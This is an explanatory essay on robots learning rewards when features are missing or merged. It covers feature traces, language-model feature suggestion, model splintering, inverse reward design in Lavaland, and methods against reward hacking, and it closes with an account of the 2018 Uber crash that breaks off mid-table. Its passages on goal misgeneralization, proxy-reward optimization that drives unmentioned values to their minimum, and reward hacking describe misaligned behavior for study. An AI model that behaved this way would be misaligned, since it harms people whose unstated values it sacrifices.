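Bobu and colleagues tested the check on an arm with seven joints, using three groups of 12 people. The first group guided the arm through complete demonstrations of moving a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot had low confidence in every combination.

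From a different starting position, however, some people's paths stayed away from both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. A missing feature can go undetected in this way whenever it is correlated with a known one. Only a demonstration in which the two do not vary together will reveal it.

The check can also raise doubts when no feature is missing. The robot's table feature added up the distance over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table immediately. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure what they wanted, but all 12 demonstrations together indicated the right feature.

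Each person in the second group pushed the arm once. The researchers then calculated what the robot's confidence would have been with and without the relevant feature on its list. Confidence was significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017). The researchers used these results to set the relationship between β̂ and the probability that the features explain a push.

The third group corrected the robot while it was learning. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot with the check produced paths significantly closer to the desired ones than a robot without it (p = 0.001). The check made no detectable difference when the feature was present. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the check, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. One would expect this from a method that prevents mistakes without supplying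 the missing feature.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing feature gets harder to detect as reward functions become more flexible, because some choice of parameters will fit almost any single correction. Low confidence can also result from an error in the model of human behavior rather than in the list of features.

### Teaching the feature by hand

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds a way for a person to teach the robot the missing feature. The robot asks the person for "feature traces" when its confidence falls below a threshold. To teach distance from the laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

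A trace doesn't tell the robot the exact value of the feature at each position, only that the value falls along the way. A neural network φ learns to turn the robot's state into a number between 0 and 1. For any two states s and s′, the method models the probability that s has the higher value as

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Training raises this probability for every pair in which s came before s′ in the same trace. It also pushes all traces toward the same starting value and the same end value, because the person should always start near 1 and finish near 0.

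A few traces provide many comparisons. One trace with 39 states contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs, so ten such traces contain 7,410. Comparing the ten starting points with each other adds 45 pairs, and comparing the end points adds another 45, for a total of 7,500.

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0 and goes back to the push that its existing features couldn't explain. That push moved the path away from the laptop, which lowered the new feature's total. The update rule therefore raises the feature's weight, and the robot plans a new path.

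A trace can only teach a difference that is present in the robot's state. If the state didn't record whether a cup is full, an owner couldn't teach the robot to treat full cups differently from empty ones.

### Traces compared with demonstrations

Experts first taught the real arm six features, using sets of 20 traces, or 40 for the two most complex features. The researchers then compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Most matched closely. The hardest feature penalized hitting either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. The network learned only the general shape of this feature.

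The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. When it received both positions and orientations, it learned accidental correlations between them, so they gave it only one or the other. To choose correctly, they had to know beforehand that distance from a laptop depends on position and that spilling depends on the angle of the cup.

Bobu and colleagues then compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from complete demonstrations of a task. This baseline had the features the robot already knew and more data, averaging 61 states per demonstration against 39 per trace. In three tasks with one feature missing, the traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data. With ten traces or demonstrations, they also led to better paths between 100 random pairs of starting points and goals (p = 0.0001). One likely reason is that a good demonstration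 never enters the space above the laptop, where a trace begins.

Another 12 people taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic prevented tests on the real arm. They gave ten traces per feature. Their features were far better than untrained ones. They were less accurate than the experts' on average, but not significantly so (p = 0.096). Rewards that used these features were more accurate than the baseline's, even though the baseline learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

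This result probably overstates what an ordinary owner could do. All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Experts also supplied the corrections that set the weights. An owner may feel uneasy about how a robot moves without knowing which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that an abstract feature such as comfort may be hard to show in a trace. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn a reward from demonstrations before they start work. The person first teaches each feature separately, then teaches how the features combine.

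### Language models that suggest features

Giving ten traces per feature is a lot of work for an owner who cares about many things. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gets the feature from a language model instead. Its method, ALGAE, gives GPT-4o a person's demonstration, the robot's path and a description of the task. GPT-4o proposes one feature that explains the difference between the two paths and writes code to compute it. The robot then fits its weights to the demonstrations, and the process repeats if its path is still too far from the person's.

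The researchers scored each path from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. In the cup and laptop task, ALGAE scored 0.93 after the laptop was moved to a new place. A language model that proposed all the features and weights at once, without seeing a demonstration, scored 0.61. A method that learned directly from the robot's full state scored 0.38, no better than choosing paths at random. But in a similar test on keeping the cup away from a person, ALGAE and the language model both scored 0.53.

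The test made the task easier for ALGAE. The prompt described the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, and the only objects it listed were a person and a laptop. The researchers also used the true features to decide when the robot had learned enough, which nobody could do in a home. Peng and colleagues note that the method works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants.

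Two papers from 2026 try to make better use of the person's time. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) observes that people keep a feature steady across demonstrations if they are consistently optimizing it. If a feature varies widely, the demonstrations may not have shown how much it matters, so the robot describes the gap in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar evidence to direct people's attention when they compare possible behaviors. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, perhaps from a language model. Neither method can measure how much a feature varies if the robot cannot compute that feature.

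*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which edits a robot's features in response to typed corrections. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, generalize it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance from a bowl. In seven simple navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE, which only adds features, scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature but 0.59 when a feature had to be generalized. Scores varied more for a language model that rewrote the whole feature list in one step, from 0.64 to 0.99.

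Twelve people then corrected simulated robots over five stages with FLEX, ALGAE and a method that only removes features. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on how well it performed the task, understood their intent and avoided unintended consequences. However, the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and these were ones most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. According to the paper, the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

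FLEX's other two operations also merge distinctions. After it removes the bowl feature, the robot again treats a path close to the bowl like one far from it, and after it generalizes a feature, the robot treats a phone like a laptop. Both changes keep the feature list short, which makes the weights easier to learn. But if the bowl is an heirloom, removing its feature recreates the problem the owner had with the laptop.

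### A new feature still needs a value

Once the robot can measure distance from the laptop, it still has to learn how much weight to give that distance. If going around the laptop takes 2 more units of effort and lowers the total of the laptop feature from 5 to 0, the robot will take the longer path only if the feature's weight is above 0.4. A push shows whether the weight should go up or down, but the designers' choice of α largely determines how much it changes, so the owner may have to push several times. FLEX learns its weights from demonstrations and ignores what a correction implies about them, so if someone asks the robot to stay even further away from the laptop, it disregards the "even further".

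The correction also doesn't show which feature the person had in mind. They may want to protect laptops, electronics, expensive things or anything the owner uses for work. On a table with one laptop, the robot would behave the same way in each case, but its behavior would differ when it carried coffee past a phone or a paper notebook. FLEX chooses electronics because a language model predicts that this is the likely intent.

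### Blue eggs and red cubes

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem "model splintering". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he defines it as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. His example from physics is the ether, the medium that physicists once believed carried light. When they abandoned it, they had to extend their old results into a new framework.

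Armstrong illustrates the problem with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A sorting robot sees two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are blue, furry eggs that glow in the dark, and "rubes" are red, smooth cubes that don't. At first the robot's model includes only color, and its reward is the number of red objects. Later the robot gets a better model that also includes shape, surface and glow.

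How should the old reward carry over? Armstrong calls a reward on the new model a refactoring if it agrees with the old one on every old case. Let f be the abstraction function from the new model to the old one, and let R be the old reward. Then R* is a refactoring if

R*(s) = R(f(s))

for every state s that can occur in the old setting. Because the four features always went together there, any weighted sum of "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" is a refactoring if its weights add up to 1. The weights can even be negative.

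| Object | Red | Cube | Average of all four | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furry, dark cube | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red, furry, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

All four rewards give the right answer for rubes and bleggs, so ordinary sorting would never distinguish the rewards. They differ on the other three objects. A robot with the last reward would turn rubes blue if it had paint, because that raises their value from 1 to 2.

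Each of these rewards gives every state of the new model exactly one value, but nothing in the robot's old data shows which reward is right. The two interpretations of carbon-14 diamonds caused the same difficulty.

### Which extensions are natural?

In Armstrong's definition, a refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no unique natural refactoring on the new model. Adding a feature doesn't always splinter the reward. If the robot only meets rubes and bleggs, all the candidate rewards agree and it can use any of them. Problems start when the features no longer occur together, either because the robot meets new objects or because it creates them.

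The definition depends heavily on the word "natural". Without it, a single new object would splinter any reward. Armstrong considers a reward that counts every red object except one new one. It agrees with the original reward on all the old cases, and one can construct a similar exception for any object. Most people would reject such a reward as contrived, but the definition still needs a rule that excludes it.

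Armstrong requires natural refactorings to be simple, and counts two of them as different only if they disagree by more than some margin. He doesn't specify how to measure simplicity or how large the margin should be, and he acknowledges that the terms are loose. Simplicity also depends on how the model describes the world. For example, a reward that is short to write in terms of temperature may be longer in terms of the difference from a standard temperature. So a designer who chooses the features also influences which extension looks natural. Simplicity also can't decide between "red" and "cube" in the example, because they are equally simple.

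Even the order in which a robot learns features can affect how it interprets its reward. Suppose a robot knows only about color when it leaves the factory and enters a world with red eggs. Its reward still counts red objects, and this remains the natural interpretation if it learns about shape afterwards. But if it compares a model that includes shape directly with the factory data, a reward that counts cubes fits just as well. Armstrong recommends always comparing new models with the original training cases, so that an early guess doesn't become fixed.

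He also proposes a way to measure how serious the splintering is. Each candidate reward r gets a weight w(r), which is higher if r is simple and fits the labeled cases. Let m(r) be the most that the AI could expect to earn by maximizing r. The measure is

Σ w(r) m(r) − m(Σ w(r) r).

Suppose the rewards "red" and "cube" each have a weight of 0.5, and the robot can keep either a red egg or a blue cube. If the robot knew which reward was right, it could always earn 1. Under the mixture, each object is worth 0.5, so the measure is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding a rube, which earns 1 under both rewards, lowers the measure to 0. When the weights add up to 1, as here, the measure is the value of learning which reward is right, like the value of identifying a stained sheet of paper.

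When the measure is high, Armstrong suggests asking a human for more labels or acting conservatively across the candidates. Inverse reward design takes a similarly conservative approach to the rewards a designer might have meant.

### Tests of concept extrapolation

Concept extrapolation is Armstrong's name for extending a concept or goal beyond the situations in which people defined it. Its main test so far is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to dodge obstacles and reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, agents often ignored it and ran to the end. Agents ignored the coin less often if the training levels had included some randomly placed coins.

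A little variety in training can be enough to separate two features. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of a level could handle coins anywhere in the level. Adding variety is the easiest solution when a designer knows which two features to separate, but it doesn't help with a pair that nobody has thought of.

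*CoinRun* (2023) presents ACE, an algorithm for concept extrapolation, as a solution to this problem. The paper calls generalization in one test environment a good start and suggests that ACE should work on many similar problems because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of model. Success in one game is weak evidence for that, since the game has one prominent alternative to the coin, while household objects have many.

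Another approach is to generate the competing interpretations deliberately. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains several models that fit the training data but make predictions that differ as much as possible on new data. If one model tracks the coin and another tracks the end of the level, a designer can see that the training data were ambiguous. Choosing between the models still requires a person or some further assumption.

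CoinRun has a right answer because its designers decided that the coin counts, but human concepts don't always have one. Armstrong describes an AI that earns a reward when people click a button to report that they are happy. Smiles and clicks usually go together, but a smiling person may leave without clicking, and a bored one may click at random. The designers could easily tell the AI what to do in those cases, but they might find it harder to decide whether someone who can't form new memories is happy in the sense they care about. If their definition leaves such people out, an AI that maximizes happiness could sacrifice these people's happiness for any other gain. Armstrong advises considering why people value happiness and applying broader preferences, such as consistency and respect for individuals. Where several answers remain, he would have the AI use a cautious mixture of them and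 accept that no further evidence will settle the matter.

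## A gridworld robot that meets lava its reward never mentioned

Armstrong's cautious mixture needs a weight for each candidate reward. Inverse reward design calculates these weights from the reward a designer wrote and the situations the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate this with a gridworld, a map of square cells on which a robot moves one cell at a time. The designer, Alice, expects the robot to meet grass, dirt and a target, so her reward favors reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then has to work on a map that also contains lava, which would destroy it. If it takes Alice's reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

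### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice chose her reward because it led to good behavior on the maps she was thinking of. So her reward is strong evidence about what she wants on those maps but weak evidence about what she wants on other maps.

As with the robot arm, each reward is a weighted sum of features, which here count the cells of each terrain that a path crosses. Let w be the weights of Alice's true reward and w̃ the weights she wrote down. On the training map M̃, a robot that follows w̃ crosses an average number of cells of each terrain, and φ̃ is the list of these averages. The true value of that behavior is w·φ̃, and the model of Alice is

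P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

Here β plays the same role as in the model of people's pushes, so a higher value means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w after seeing what Alice wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability, and Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents the robot from favoring a candidate just because that candidate scores every behavior highly.

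Suppose Alice can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot over ten dirt cells on the training map and one that sends it over ten grass cells. She writes the first. Let β be 1, and let four candidates for her true reward be equally likely at first.

| Dirt | Grass | Lava | Chance that Alice writes the dirt reward | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −10 | 0.953 | 0.476 |
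| 0.1 | −0.2 | +10 | 0.953 | 0.476 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | −10 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | +10 | 0.047 | 0.024 |

Under the weights in the top row, the dirt path is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the grass path is worth 10 × (−0.2) = −2, so Alice writes the dirt reward with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻²), or 0.953. The lava weight doesn't affect this probability because neither path crosses lava. After seeing her reward, the robot assigns odds of 20 to 1 that she prefers dirt to grass, but every possible lava weight keeps its prior probability, so −10 and +10 remain equally likely.

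On larger problems the robot can only approximate Z(w), because computing it exactly requires planning a path for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other proceeds as if Alice had demonstrated the behavior that the written reward produces β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

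### Planning for the worst candidate

In the example, lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will cross it whenever that saves time. Averaging discards the uncertainty that the robot has just worked out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of candidates wᵢ from the posterior and choose the path ξ whose worst score is highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)].

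The researchers also tried taking the minimum separately for each cell of the path and adding up the results. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, which is also new, and there are only two sampled candidates. One values lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other reverses the two values. The whole path scores 0 under both, so its worst case under the formula above is 0. Taken cell by cell, the worst case is −20. The cell-by-cell version was substantially more robust in their tests. They think this is because each terrain can get its bad value from a different sample, while the whole-path version needs one sample with bad values for all of them.

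The result of worst-case planning also depends on where each candidate reward puts its zero. Adding the same amount to every option's score under one reward doesn't change which option scores highest under that reward, but it can change which option has the best worst case. In the table below, a robot has two candidate rewards, A and B, and can take either a direct route over unknown terrain or a detour.

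| Baseline | Direct route under A, B | Detour under A, B | Worst case for each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 2 | 6, 3 | 2 and 3 | Detour |
| Direct route counts as 0 | 0, 0 | −4, 1 | 0 and −4 | Direct route |
| Detour counts as 0 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 | −1 and 0 | Detour |

Whatever the baseline, candidate A scores the direct route 4 higher than the detour, and candidate B scores the detour 1 higher than the direct route. A robot that averaged the two would always take the direct route, which has an average advantage of 1.5. The worst-case planner picks whichever route is the baseline, because the baseline counts as 0 and wins unless some alternative is better under every candidate.

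The baseline therefore determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If the starting state is given a reward of 0, the robot stays where it is. If the average feature counts from training are given a reward of 0, it tries to behave as it would have on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a baseline that adjusts for the total reward available under each candidate. The training baseline worked best, probably because the new maps were similar enough to the old one that a familiar kind of path usually existed. The researchers expect the best baseline to vary with the situation.

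### Results in Lavaland

The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how many runs entered a lava cell and compared their method with a robot that took the written reward literally.

In the easiest version, the robot had a feature for lava that Alice's reward had ignored. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning avoided the lava far more reliably than literal planning did. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot couldn't tell from the training data which sensor Alice's reward should have relied on, so with worst-case planning it headed for cells that both sensors identified as the target.

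In a harder version, the robot saw each cell as 50 numbers instead of a terrain label. The numbers were drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she forgot that lava might exist. In one variant, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of numbers, so reward functions that matched on dirt and grass could give it very different scores. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as it had when lava had its own feature.

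In the other variant, Alice trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and wrote her reward in terms of those labels. Both robots did much worse. The classifier had to give every lava cell one of the three labels, and it had a good chance of labeling at least one "target". If a map has ten lava cells and the classifier mislabels each one this way with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one false target is 65 percent. The inference also became harder, because the behavior was planned using the labels, but the robot had to explain it using a reward that was linear in the original numbers.

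### If lava looks like dirt

Inverse reward design therefore needs lava to look different from familiar terrain. If the robot's model merges lava with dirt by representing both with the same features, every candidate reward gives them the same value. The candidates in the first table value dirt at 0.1 or −0.2, so the largest penalty any of them gives for entering the lava is 0.2. The robot drives in, although the true penalty is 10.

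More evidence about the reward would not help. Training maps that are mostly dirt show clearly what Alice thinks of dirt, so the robot's posterior for dirt is rightly narrow. The robot is uncertain about what each terrain is worth, but not about whether a cell it classifies as dirt is really dirt. To represent uncertainty about the classification, it needs to split the merged state.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the robot describes terrain by the red, green and blue in its color, it can tell lava from dirt, but no weighted sum of the three colors is likely to match the true reward. The robot's candidate rewards then omit a distinction it can detect, much as the robot arm's omitted the laptop.

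On the test maps, lava would make up 5 of every 71.5 cells that the merged model classifies as dirt, or about 7 percent. Suppose someone tells the robot this proportion. Reaching the target is worth 10, and driving into lava makes the whole trip worth −50. A short route crosses two cells that look like dirt. A longer route stays on grass, which reduces the reward by 3. If a share q of the dirt-like cells are lava, independently of each other, the short route is safe with probability (1 − q)².

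| Plan | Average value, q = 0.01 | Average value, q = 0.07 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8.81 | 1.89 | −50 |
| Grass route | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that averages takes the short route when q is below about 0.025 and the grass route otherwise. A worst-case planner always takes the grass route, so at q = 0.01 it earns 1.81 less per trip than it would on the short route. As with the stained paper and the insurance plans, averaging works well only if the split is accurate. A robot that believes q is 0.01 when it is 0.07 takes the short route and earns 5.11 less per trip than it would on the grass route.

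If there is no grass route, a planner that averages still chooses the short route at either value of q, but the worst-case planner stays put and earns nothing. This would happen often, because 71.5 percent of the cells on the test maps would look like dirt. With a separate feature for lava, the robot only has to avoid the 5 percent of cells that are lava. Worst-case planning therefore gives up much less reward when the uncertain state is rare than when the world model merges a rare danger into a common state.

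### When optimization drives an omitted attribute down

The robot meets lava by accident. Some other things the reward omits are at greater risk, because neglecting them frees resources for what the reward includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove conditions under which this neglect must lead to a bad outcome.

In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and every attribute has a minimum. The robot maximizes a fixed reward that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

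If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's reward ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. The outcome can still be acceptable if the minimum is tolerable or the gains are worth the loss.

Their main theorem adds a condition under which optimizing an incomplete reward is guaranteed to reduce true utility severely. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. True utility must then eventually fall to u or below, however low u is, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The result holds for any continuous reward that increases with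 the attributes it mentions, and for any method of optimizing it. The condition is also necessary, since if it fails, some incomplete reward can be optimized without this guaranteed loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below 0, and the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a utility of 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources toward these, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07, and stops there only because diversity and well-being have reached 0 and can't go lower.

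Diminishing returns cause the decline. Each further unit of revenue uses more resources than the last, so the system has to give up more diversity and well-being for it. Without diminishing returns, the theorem's condition can fail. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum can't exceed 10, the robot can exchange one for the other forever while utility stays at 10.

The theorem covers attributes that compete for resources with something included in the reward. The vase on the short path is at risk in this way because protecting it lowers the parcel robot's reward by one point per delivery. The theorem doesn't cover the photographs in the study, since discarding one frees no more space than discarding a blank sheet.

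Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its reward is a real gain in utility. They acknowledge that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Merging makes it harder still, because a robot whose model has one state for "vase broken" and "vase intact" can break the vase while keeping everything in its model the same.

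### Does worst-case planning leave the robot idle?

The same paper includes a strong version of the objection that caution leads to paralysis. A robot might raise a rewarded attribute by a tiny amount ε while lowering an omitted one by 1/ε. If the designers plan for the worst behavior consistent with the reward, their best option is to switch the robot off immediately, which yields a gain of 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and avoid it by assuming that the robot sacrifices omitted attributes only to increase rewarded ones, so it never wastes resources. If designers then reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, small changes are guaranteed to increase utility. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to reward at the start, when they are at 1 and the others are at 7. Once all four reach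 5, they are equally valuable at the margin and the designers should stop. The guarantee depends on people updating the reward before the robot has changed the world too much.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept a milder form of the criticism, that their robot avoids anything new, even a giant pot of gold in their example. In the first table, the unknown terrain was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, but the planner ignored the chance of +10. They expect the robot to need to ask the designer follow-up questions. A later project, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, recalculates the probabilities of the candidate rewards as batches of test data arrive, so the early caution need not be permanent.

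Another reply is to limit caution to the terrains whose value is in doubt. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated ground robot that learns from demonstrations on grass, dirt and road, and later meets water. For each terrain, the method measures how spread out the probabilities of the possible reward weights are, from 0 (certainty) to 1 (complete ignorance), and then picks cautious weights for the uncertain terrains. The robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three tests, and took less risk than related methods in all three. After training, the method plans with a single reward function, which is faster than comparing many candidates.

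This kind of caution can take little computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to calculate how probable different rewards are, given demonstrations. In a small gridworld, a robot could cut across one tile of unknown value or go around it. When it averaged over the possible rewards, the shortcut was worth 8.0 and the way around 5.2, so it took the shortcut. When it subtracted two standard deviations from each average, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the robot went around.

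Bajgar and colleagues also measured how much caution lowers a robot's score on 100 random maps, where random behavior earns 0 and the best possible behavior earns 100. A robot that planned for the average of the candidate rewards scored 70.8, and a cautious one that planned for the worst tenth of them scored 66.9. Over that worst tenth, the cautious robot averaged 49.7 and the other 49.0, a difference well within the margin of error. With a slower and more exact calculation of the probabilities, caution raised the worst-tenth average from 59.9 to 62.1 and left the true score about the same. Caution therefore had little effect on either measure on these maps. Every cell had its own reward in the model, so the tests contained no merged states.

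Designers can also use an existing policy as the baseline. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the written reward has a known correlation r with the true one in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. They plan for the worst reward that fits this assumption. Let g be a new policy's average written reward, on a scale where the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let D measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. With the true reward on the same scale, the new policy improves on the reference by at least

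r g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

Suppose g = 2 and D = 13. At r = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.49. At r = 0.8, it is −0.2, so the new policy might be worse and the planner would keep the reference policy. A robot with a useful reference policy can therefore fall back on it when in doubt instead of stopping. But if the new policy does something the reference policy never did, there is no limit to how much worse it could be.

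Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and tomato watering, and on training a language model. Their method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that only penalized departures from the reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward. To prevent excessive caution, they also tried restricting the candidate rewards to weighted sums of known features. That version lost some of its advantage when the test rewards used features it had not seen in training. In the pandemic task, the written reward left out political consequences. Restricting the candidates reduces caution, but it may rule out the true reward.

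A merge would also weaken the guarantee. If the model records lava as dirt, driving into lava counts as visiting dirt, which the reference policy does often. D therefore stays low, and the planner detects no departure from familiar behavior. Even without merging, Liu and colleagues found that the network they used to estimate D might miss rare events, a problem they leave open.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, criticizes methods that are equally pessimistic everywhere. The paper's method trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, collects several ratings of the reward, and gives a reward less weight when the networks or the raters disagree. This cut reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly in a way its designers didn't want, by up to 93.6 percent. The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where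 disagreement is high.

Merged states can break that assumption, since networks that all receive "dirt" as input may confidently predict the same wrong value. The raters could still reveal the problem if they saw the actual cells. Suppose they rate real dirt at 0.1 and lava at −10, and 7 percent of the cells labeled "dirt" are lava. The ratings for "dirt" would then have a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 0 if every cell were real dirt. Singha's raters were simulated, and the paper doesn't test this use. The robot would also become cautious around all dirt, because the ratings show that the category is mixed but not which cells are dangerous. And if the raters saw only Alice's training maps, they would have no lava to rate.

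## The 2018 Uber crash and the handing of decisions to a human

A car at 44 miles per hour can't stop and wait for its designer to answer a question, as a robot in a gridworld can. Uber's solution was to put a person in the driver's seat of each self-driving test car to take over in an emergency. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timed record of how the software classified the woman.

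### Five seconds of changing classifications

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and from the object's earlier positions. The typical goal for a vehicle, for example, was to continue along its lane. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

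The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
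| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around her that treated her as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked.

None of the software's predictions had her crossing the road. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

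Her positions alone would have been enough to predict that she would enter the car's path. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB report, she was about 10 feet from the lane to the car's left when the radar first detected her. She had just entered that lane 1.7 seconds later, so she was walking at roughly 6 feet per second. At that speed she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.3 seconds and reach the car's path 1.6 seconds before impact. The car's data show her partly in its path 1.5 seconds before impact. The car could have made this simple forecast 3.9 seconds before impact, when, by the NTSB's calculation, a driver could have waited another 1.9 seconds and still stopped in time by braking fully.

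### The last second

By the time the software detected the emergency, avoiding the collision required harder braking than its limit of 7 meters per second squared. It therefore began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

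After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The delay probably made less difference than the lost positions did, because the best chance to avoid her had already passed by 1.2 seconds before impact. According to its recorded speeds, the car covered about 22 meters in that time. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, braking at once would have reduced it to about 23.

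### Which of these failures were merges?

| What went wrong | Was it a merge? | Uber's change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The software dropped her earlier positions when her class changed | Yes. A person partway across the road and an object that had just appeared became the same state | It keeps the positions |
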